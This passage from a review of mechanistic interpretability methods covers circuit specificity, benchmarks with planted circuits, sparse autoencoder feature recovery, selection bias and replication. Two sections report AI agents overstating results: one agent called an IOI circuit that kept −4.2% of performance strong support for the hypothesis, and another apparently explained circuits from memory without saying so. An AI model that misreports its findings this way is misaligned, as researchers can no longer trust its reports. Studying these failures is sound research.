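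Neuron circuits, by contrast, were fairly specific, but most of the neurons that mattered on one example did not recur on others. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Li and Subramani found 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the IOI examples, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared latents represented the sentence template, while the latents that picked out the name varied with the example. If so, selecting only recurring latents would miss the ones that picked out the name.

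The choice of method affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Two random selections of 10% of the components would have an index of about 0.05, so both overlaps are well above chance. In one Gemma model, EAP-IG returned identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could not have noticed this.

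### How much of the low specificity comes from size

A top-10% circuit can include most of a model's MLP blocks, because these blocks dominate many such circuits and a model has few of them. On addition, the EAP-IG circuit for Gemma 2 2B contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, or more than 90% of its MLP neurons. Setting nearly every MLP block to zero would probably ruin a model's performance on almost anything. Once accuracy has fallen as far as it can, removing one circuit can't lower it more than removing another, so the specificity gap has to be close to zero.

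The neuron circuits in the same model had 2,242 neurons on average, about 1% of the total. Removing them left much more of the network intact, which could explain part of their higher specificity. Li and Subramani attribute the contrast mainly to the use of finer units, but their comparison changes both the size of the units and the amount removed. Their results at other circuit sizes suggest that the amount matters. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. For neurons, raising K from 10% to 30% lowered the average gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG.

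The matched control has the same problem. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for every addition example included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. This left no MLP blocks outside the circuit for a control set with the same number of them, so the circuit's necessity score is hard to interpret. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the control.

The objection about size applies less to another of their experiments. For pairs of tasks, they ablated the components shared by both circuits separately from those in only one. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, which is hard to explain by the shared MLP blocks alone. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So the method can find task-specific components,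 but it did not for most of these tasks.

### When a computation really is shared or spread out

A circuit can be real without being specific to one task, because a network may use the same components for several tasks that have steps in common. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 medium with a task in which the model has to give the colour of one object from a list, and found that the two circuits shared 78% of their heads. Some heads that help with IOI by suppressing the wrong name were inactive on the colour task. When the researchers intervened to make these heads act as they do on IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

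That intervention is much better evidence for a shared algorithm than the 78% overlap. Li and Subramani point out that overlap alone can't distinguish a step that two tasks share from a component that every task needs. Testing unrelated tasks, such as addition, helps. If ablating a head harms performance on IOI and the colour task but not on addition, the two tasks plausibly share a step. If it also harms addition, the head may be doing something more general.

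Li and Subramani looked for such general components in Llama 3.2 3B and found 17 that belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they suggest may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another directed much of its attention to the digits in addition problems and to the names in IOI sentences. This head may perform a real step in each task, such as retrieving the relevant item, without being specific to any of them.

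A computation can also be spread across much of the network. If a behaviour depends on half the connections, an accurate circuit will include all of them, and a smaller one would leave out part of the mechanism. In both situations the researchers have failed to localise the behaviour, so they can't claim that the circuit isolates how the model does this task, although the components they list may still contribute to it. This matters in practice because someone who edits a shared component to change one behaviour will probably change others.

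None of these studies argues for a maximum circuit size. Elimadi requires a set of connections to recover at least 85% of the behaviour before calling it a circuit, but this threshold concerns faithfulness rather than size. Li and Subramani try several sizes without treating any as correct, and Shi and colleagues test whether each connection is needed. A fixed percentage would be hard to justify, since the IOI circuit is 24% of GPT-2 small by one count and 1.1% by another. Reporting faithfulness at several sizes is more informative, along with how much removing the circuit harms performance on a few related and unrelated tasks. The ablations should be small enough that accuracy on those tasks does not fall to its minimum.

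## Testing the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

The two circuits built from known programs passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, while the four from trained models each failed at least one. Nobody knows exactly how the trained models work, so it is hard to tell whether those circuits were wrong or the tests were too strict. Researchers can settle this only in networks where they built the mechanism in themselves.

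When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, they can count a search's false positives and false negatives separately, which a faithfulness score doesn't do. Suppose a planted circuit has ten connections and a search returns eight, six of which belong to the circuit. The search has made two false positives (connections it should not have reported) and four false negatives (connections it missed).

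### Building a circuit into a network

One way to plant a circuit is to calculate the network's weights from a program instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs written in a small language called RASP. The compiler turns instructions that apply a function to each position separately into MLP blocks, and instructions that average a value over selected positions into attention heads.

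For example, one program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP block first outputs 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other character, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input and one for each of these two results.

Trained networks are not this tidy. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. They therefore used the compiled networks as blueprints and trained new ones to follow them. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a head or an MLP block, then trained the network to meet three conditions:

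1. Its output is correct.
2. If researchers replace an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
3. If they do the same to a component with no assigned step, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition. To see why this matters, suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and the network's output is A + B − C, where A = 3x + 2 and both B and C equal x. The network meets the first two conditions because B and C cancel. But patching B alone from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the output, so B affects the result even though it is outside the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues found components like B in networks trained without the third condition.

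The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Even in these networks, the "true" circuit depends on the intervention. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. The third condition allows a component to contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes. The researchers concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many people consider zero ablation unreliable.

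### How often circuit searches are wrong

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison of the two, on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives error counts for the same 16 cases. CircuitLasso-linear is a method that penalises extra connections:

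| Method | False positives per network | False negatives per network | Share of errors that are misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso-linear | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% |
| EAP | 0.85 | About 2.2 | 72% |

So in these networks, a connection's absence from a circuit was weaker evidence than its presence. How much weaker depends on the cutoff, since a more lenient one would add both correct and incorrect connections. On 11 of the 16 networks, each method made the same number of errors in all three trials. Repeating the search would probably not have exposed many of these errors, although equal counts don't prove that the same connections were wrong each time.

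### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most benchmarks have to do without a known answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions. (MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.) Their models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuit for any of these combinations, so one part of the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, the main score is:

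distance from the model = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

A score of 0 is best. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections make up half of the range, while those with less than 5% make up only a twentieth. A method could therefore get a very good score even if its smallest circuits, which are the most useful as explanations, were poor.

The exception is a small IOI network that Mueller and colleagues trained in the InterpBench manner. For this network they report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. The IOI results for six of the methods were:

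| Method | Distance from the model, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC, planted network (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged along inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged along activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP, replacements from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average replacements | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

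Exact patching had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the planted network. EAP with average replacements was far behind on GPT-2 small but nearly the best on the planted network. A good faithfulness score on one network therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right connections in another. Because the two networks are different, the table doesn't prove that the methods with the best faithfulness scores on GPT-2 small were wrong for that network.

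Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored poorly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. Too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than well below it, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason. They also note that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The version of EAP-IG that averages along inputs had the best faithfulness scores across all the tasks.

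The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. When the variable was the position of the correct option in the multiple-choice task, average interchange intervention accuracy in Gemma-2 was 79% for DAS, 56% for ordinary dimensions and 48% for SAE latents.

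None of these variables is known to exist in the models, because the algorithms are hypotheses about what the models do. When the researchers looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, every method performed at chance in Gemma-2. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma-2 may add numbers without using it.

### Recovering planted features

To test SAEs, researchers can generate activations from features they have chosen, without using a network. Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the comparisons with frozen SAEs, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. They made each activation by adding about 20 of these together at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

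When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs, which limit active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200 features. They still explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the other two types, also recovered almost none. The researchers suggest that the stricter limit in TopK allows fewer alternative solutions.

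They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four SAE types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features accounted for roughly 55% of all activity and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest half of the features with little increase in reconstruction error.

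This test is demanding because 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. It also adds structure that real concepts probably have. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when a "dog" feature is.

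The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 on this data. This is not directly comparable to the 7% to 9%, because the F1 score compares each latent with the feature it matches best and ignores features that no latent matches. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features had no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

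Probes trained on the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier could read the information from the activations. Every feature was also linear by construction, so the SAEs' failure here cannot be explained by nonlinear features, a common defence of SAEs.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE had recovered the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features badly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the data. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the data using only their first few latents, had mediocre reconstruction but the best latents. On Korznikov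 and colleagues' data, however, Matryoshka SAEs were among those that failed, so the ranking of SAE types also depends on which artificial data is used.

### Explanations that reach the same output another way

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers use it to describe what the layer computes, but this description can also be wrong if the transcoder predicts the right output by a different method from the layer's.

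Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, tests a transcoder on a network that takes the absolute value of each input. The network computes each output as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these two pieces for every input. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to this point and produced the whole answer, although the network has no such mechanism.

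The reason is sparsity, as with the "blue square" latents. Three ordinary features would have to be active on the repeated point, but one special feature is enough. An example of such a feature is:

(1, 1, 1) × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

At (1, 1, 1), this gives the correct output. If the first input falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, whereas the real network gives (0.9, 1, 1). Checking how each output responds to small input changes therefore exposes the false mechanism. When Olah trained the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs, the special feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. He calls the results very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be the right goal for networks with superposition.

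A transcoder can also leave out a step of the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. The forum post about this work describes a hand-built network that calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second combines them. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. The real network does depend on the second step, and it breaks when the link between its layers is cut.

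One commenter wanted to see inputs on which the two give different outputs, since the transcoder had seen all 16 possible binary inputs. That would show whether the missing step leads to wrong predictions, but it isn't needed to show that the circuit diagram is wrong.

### The error rates of the warning signs

No one seems to have published a study of how often a real planted circuit fails a stability test. Such a study would search for planted circuits on many bootstrapped datasets and count how often a correct result fell below a threshold, such as the Jaccard index of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues proposed.

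It is hard to say how much a failed test should count without knowing how often correct circuits fail it too. Suppose that 80 of 100 published circuits are correct and 20 are artefacts, and that 12 of the artefacts fail a stability test. If 12 of the correct circuits also fail, a circuit that fails has a 50% chance of being an artefact. If 48 of them fail, the chance is 12 in 60, or 20%, the same as before the test.

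Some studies have measured errors in the scores researchers use to choose between findings. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method, and counts how often the one that behaves worse on new examples gets the higher faithfulness score. For one set of EAP-IG circuits, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when the replacement activations came from another input and 46.2% when they were averages, while choosing at random would be wrong about half the time.

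*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested three common SAE scores on 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data and on a perfect SAE built from the true features. One score, spurious correlation removal, measures whether ablating a few latents can remove a probe's bias, such as relying on gender when it should detect a profession. At its usual setting, this score ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. When the test ablated 500 latents instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score lower.

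The accuracy of probes that use a few latents was the best measure, and it usually rose with the quality of the dictionary. But with 16 latents, probes on nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even when the SAE's latents matched the true features poorly. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability scores this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

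### How far planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

The InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones in some respects. Gupta and colleagues compared both with networks trained ordinarily on the same tasks. In the task they illustrate, the InterpBench network's weights were distributed much like the ordinary network's. Across 11 tasks, the InterpBench networks also resembled the ordinary ones more than the compiled ones did in how ablating the components that ACDC rejected affected accuracy.

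Networks with planted mechanisms are still very small, and each performs a single task. They also lack much of the redundancy that makes circuits in language models hard to identify, because training penalises a network when patching a planted component does not change the output as the algorithm predicts. A backup head that took over from the patched component would incur this penalty. A stability test would therefore probably raise fewer false alarms on these networks than on GPT-2.

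Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't find it in a large model. That is reasonable unless planting the circuit caused the failure. They noticed that gradients in their networks were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy, which could explain why plain EAP did so badly. However, EAP was among the better methods on the planted IOI network in MIB.

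The same caution applies to artificial features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced several patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models, including the good latents and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. But they had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly those features are correlated, and they acknowledge that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate. Chanin found that such choices can change whether a test appears to work. The spurious correlation score correlated with the true quality of an SAE at 0.90 on one variant of the artificial data and at −0.10 on another, with the other variants in between.

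## Replications, audits and effect sizes out of line with earlier work

Researchers who plant a mechanism can check a finding against a known answer. For a real language model, the closest substitute is earlier work on the same behaviour. If previous studies found that ablating one head typically lowers the logit difference by 5% to 15%, a new head with an effect of 80% is worth rechecking, and so is a well-known head that no longer shows an effect.

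### What an unusual effect can mean

The simplest explanation is a bug. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of attention heads that supposedly cause biased outputs, describes an experiment in which the code for masking heads had silently become detached, so the experiment ran normally but masked nothing. Its summary statistics looked just like those of heads that have no effect. The researchers' code now checks at the start of each run, and at intervals afterwards, that the mask is on.

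A different baseline can also change which heads a procedure selects. When the researchers tried to reproduce an old selection of ten heads using the procedure in their paper, they recovered only three. The old selection had scored heads against a different reference layer, and correcting the reference layer alone recovered seven.

The metric can also change the size of an effect. Hanna and colleagues scored their greater-than circuit in two ways. If YY is the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit ending y, then:

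probability difference = total p(y) for y above YY − total p(y) for all other y

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

| Metric | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 81.7% | 72.7% | 89% |
| Cutoff sharpness | 6% | 8% | 133% |

Both rows describe the same circuit in the same experiment. The first share also depends on the baseline used as zero. When the researchers corrupted the circuit's inputs and left the rest of the model alone, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. With that value as the baseline, the circuit recovers (72.7 + 36.6)/(81.7 + 36.6), or 92%.

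An unusual effect can also be a real discovery. One check is to run the new code on a well-studied component, such as a name mover head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. If the code reproduces the published effect there, a bug or a different baseline is a less likely explanation for the unusual result. Selection could still explain it, because selection can inflate an effect even when the code is correct.

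### Choosing the largest of many effects

Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect on a task, and a researcher measures each head's effect on a set of prompts with a standard error of 0.05 logits. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest estimate will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or 0.13 logits. A head with that estimate would have a p-value of about 0.005 if it were tested on its own. The ten largest estimates will average about 1.9 standard errors above zero.

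If the researcher measures the same heads again on fresh prompts, their average effect will be about zero. They looked important the first time because the researcher picked the heads with the largest estimates, which were inflated by chance errors that are unlikely to recur on new prompts. The largest estimate also tends to grow with the number of candidates. Among 32,491 connections with no effect, it would be about 4.1 standard errors above zero.

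Real effects also shrink when researchers select them this way. If true effects vary between heads with a standard deviation of τ around zero, and each measurement has a standard error of σ, then on average:

true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Half of the measured effect disappears on fresh data when τ equals σ, but only a tenth does when τ is three times σ. Selection therefore inflates measured effects most when they are barely larger than the noise.

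Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder was often the one who had overestimated the oil the most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to leaderboards of language models and points out that the bias remains even if nobody has trained on the test questions, because a model can rank highly through lucky errors as well as ability. Similarly, held-out prompts give an unbiased estimate for a circuit only if researchers didn't also use them to choose it.

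The best-known precedent comes from brain imaging. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. The paper became known for the phrase "voodoo correlations". It argued that these figures were higher than the measurements should allow. Reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated, and it limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate:

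highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the limit on the correlation between them is about 0.75. The method sections seldom explained how researchers had obtained such high correlations, so Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles. They attributed the high correlations to non-independent analysis. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion*, a review of this research, explains that in such an analysis researchers first choose the voxels that pass a threshold, then analyse the same data from those voxels again.

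Nichols and Poline (2009) replied in a commentary that the argument was overstated and cast suspicion on sound statistical methods. They thought it consisted of points the field already knew, including the need to correct for multiple tests. Another commentary, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), described the problem as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to brain imaging. Interpretability researchers also search thousands of candidates, so there is good reason to expect the same bias in their work.

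Selection can create a misleading pattern as well as a large effect size. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average activity does not change after a treatment. If researchers group the neurons by their activity beforehand, the quiet ones seem to become more active and the active ones less so. Much of this apparent change can be due to chance, because a neuron that was unusually quiet in one measurement will usually be closer to average in the next.

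The remedy is to select heads and measure their effect on separate data. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) screened heads on one set of prompts, ranked the survivors on a second, and then fixed the choice. It calculated the replacement activations from a third set and measured the final effect on a fourth, which had different names and sentence templates. If the effect is much smaller on the final set than on the earlier ones, the difference shows roughly how much selection and narrow prompts had inflated it.

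### What must match before comparing two effects

Before researchers call an effect too large or too small, they should check that the two studies agree on the following:

- the network, including its size and stage of training
- the prompts, and whether the full model can do the task on them
- the unit, such as a head, a connection, or a head at one token position
- the intervention, including what replaces the activation
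- the metric, and whether it is a ratio of averages or an average of ratios
- what counts as 0% and 100%, and whether either study subtracted the score of a randomised network
- whether the researchers chose the component using the data on which they measured its effect

Comparing two effect sizes requires the uncertainty of both estimates. Suppose one study reports an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and another reports 0.45 with a standard error of 0.10. The difference is 0.15, and its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.11. The second effect is 50% larger, but the studies don't clearly disagree.

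*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. It would therefore have been wrong to dismiss either result as an artefact because the other study contradicted it.

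Comparing effect sizes is still only a rule of thumb in interpretability. Validating it would require repeating published experiments and checking whether unusually large effects held up less often than the others, and no one seems to have done this. Interpretability researchers also seldom have a theoretical limit on effect size like the one Vul and colleagues used. Earlier effects may be too large if researchers mostly published their best results, so a smaller effect in a replication may be more accurate.

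### The greater-than circuit and its replication

Researchers sometimes repeat an analysis with a different method and compare the mechanisms as well as the numbers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for the greater-than task.

In the original analysis, Hanna and colleagues concluded that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 make later years more likely. The layer 8 block works mainly through the other three. Corrupting its direct contribution to the output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its contribution through later blocks lowered it by 39%.

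They then looked inside block 10 and found that no single neuron compares the years. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the scores of the possible answers, and its activation only makes the pattern stronger or weaker. It might raise the scores of years above 60, for example, but it can't move that cutoff to 30 when the start year changes. The ten most important neurons added together produced a rough greater-than comparison.

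The circuit also explained behaviour outside the original template. On two reworded versions of the task, it recovered 98.8% and 88.9% of performance by itself. On a sequence of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding another MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. It was also active when it shouldn't have been, as in "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", where the model favoured larger numbers although years BC count down. A circuit that accounts for the model's mistakes as well as its right answers is less likely to be an artefact of the original prompts.

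Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features across 12 layers. It traced the most influential features for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then calculated how much each of these features raised or lowered the logit of every possible answer for about 100 start years.

The main result recurred. Several of the most influential features made large years more likely and small ones less likely, and some were also active before large numbers in other contexts, such as prices and percentages. But there were also features that the original analysis had not described:

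| Feature | Start years for which it was active | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Nearly all, with little variation | Favours years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | Favours years from about 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Favours years around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Favours small years, which is wrong for this task |
| Even and odd | Odd years | Favours even years |

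Goodfire also reports that the heatmaps of its features, like those of the original neurons, had vertical columns. This similarity is weak evidence of replication. A transcoder feature, like a neuron, adds a fixed pattern scaled by its activation, so its heatmap will have columns whatever the feature represents.

For the same reason, one result that surprised Goodfire's researchers differs less from the earlier work than it seems to. The large-number feature could favour 62 when the start year was 90, but so can a single neuron, and Hanna and colleagues had said that none of their neurons performed the comparison alone. A fairer test would add up the contributions of the top features and check whether the cutoff follows the start year.

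The narrow features are harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues had left open the possibility that the MLP blocks work like a lookup table of memorised years, and a feature for the year 11 would fit that. The feature could also come from the transcoder, like the special-purpose feature in Olah's toy example. The prompt matters too, because a search on a sentence containing 1711 will find features for 11. Goodfire acknowledges that combining many prompts, as the original study did, might remove some of the distracting features. Ablating the corresponding directions in GPT-2 itself would help show whether the model uses them.

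The replication therefore supports the general claim that GPT-2's MLP blocks contain components that favour larger numbers. It provides little evidence about the attention heads, because the transcoder replaces only MLP blocks and the researchers analysed only features at the last token.

### Checking the code as well as the paper

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that audits interpretability research by reading the report, inspecting the code and rerunning it. Its checklist covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the experiments run and can be repeated, and whether the findings hold for new data or models.

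They tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten exploring open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. Human reviewers found 87 failures using the same checklist, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them, or 77%. It also reported 51 failures that the reviewers had missed. Some examples show how different the failures were:

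| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The conclusion contradicts the result | A replication of the IOI circuit said the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| The circuit loses to a control | Ablating a circuit for unanswerable questions had 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation |
| The test uses only part of the data | A study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples, but the full dataset gave 0.72 |
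| Code is missing | A repository for removing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments |
| The code does not run | A notebook for a study of how models track beliefs was not a valid file |

The effect in the IOI replication was clearly out of line with earlier work, since Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. Something had probably gone wrong in the replication, but its conclusion still agreed with the original paper. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published result. In the acronym example, by contrast, the corrected figure was better than the original, and the problem was an undisclosed choice.

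At least one reproducibility check failed for 93% of the outputs, and at least one coherence check failed for 80%. These percentages do not mean that most of the findings were artefacts, because the checks include missing significance tests, repeated code, and errors that an agent made early and then fixed. Bai and colleagues also ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run, which catches more problems but produces more false alarms. The effect-size check tested whether an effect was large enough to support the conclusion, not whether it matched earlier work, and only 6.7% of outputs failed it.

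The comparison with humans is also rough. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one checked each output, so the 51 extra failures have not all been independently confirmed as errors. The human reviewers also caught 20 failures that the system missed. In one, an agent reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron as an average over several tasks, when it came from translation alone. Still, agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45% on average when the system could not see or run the code, which suggests that reading a paper is not enough to find many of these problems.

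### When the published answer is remembered or wrong

Comparing a new explanation with a published one assumes that the new one is independent and that the published one is right. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested both assumptions. They gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could run experiments such as activation patching. Another language model judged that the agent's explanations often matched those in the papers.

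But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. Its explanations during the experiments had given little sign of this, because they never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terminology. For another task, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running anything.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

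result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

An agent working purely from memory should do equally well at every α. The tested agent's accuracy on IOI fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it depended on the evidence. At lower values its accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

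The published explanations also had problems. Earlier research had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still describe part of what the head does, but an agent that disagreed with it would have lost points for a reasonable answer.

They therefore propose a test that does not need published explanations. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used these swaps to score how cohesive each grouping of heads was, from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups averaged −0.28. The published groups for a task about coloured objects scored only 0.02, though random groups again scored much lower. The test can show that heads belong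 together, but not whether a description of their function is correct.

### Assumptions that studies share

A replication can also repeat an assumption that neither study states. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstated assumptions in ten interpretability papers. For activation patching, one assumption is that the chosen components account for every pathway behind the behaviour. Another is that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway, which did happen in Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

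None of the ten papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining what else had to be true, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

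They chose the papers by hand and one person coded them all, so the counts do not describe the field as a whole. Some of the coding is also questionable. They say that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They also record no test that could have proved that paper wrong, although the completeness test could have, and the circuit failed the hardest version of it.

A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The recommendation is sensible without these figures, because a reader can't judge whether a replication tests an assumption that nobody has written down.

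### What agreement with earlier work can show

How much agreement is worth depends on what the second study changed. A study can only expose a mistake that it does not repeat:

| What the second study does | What agreement makes less likely | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code on the same data | The authors reported their results incorrectly | The code has a bug |
| Writes new code for the same data | The code has a bug | The finding depends on those prompts, or selection inflated it |
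| Uses new prompts after fixing the choice of components | Selection or chance produced the effect | The method produces the same artefact each time |
| Uses a different method on the same network | One method produced the artefact | Both methods rely on the same false assumption |

These categories are approximate. A different method may depend on the first study if researchers adjusted its settings until it recovered the known circuit. Researchers often use a famous circuit this way when developing a new search method. Recovering the circuit is then evidence about the method, but counting it as new evidence for the circuit would be circular.

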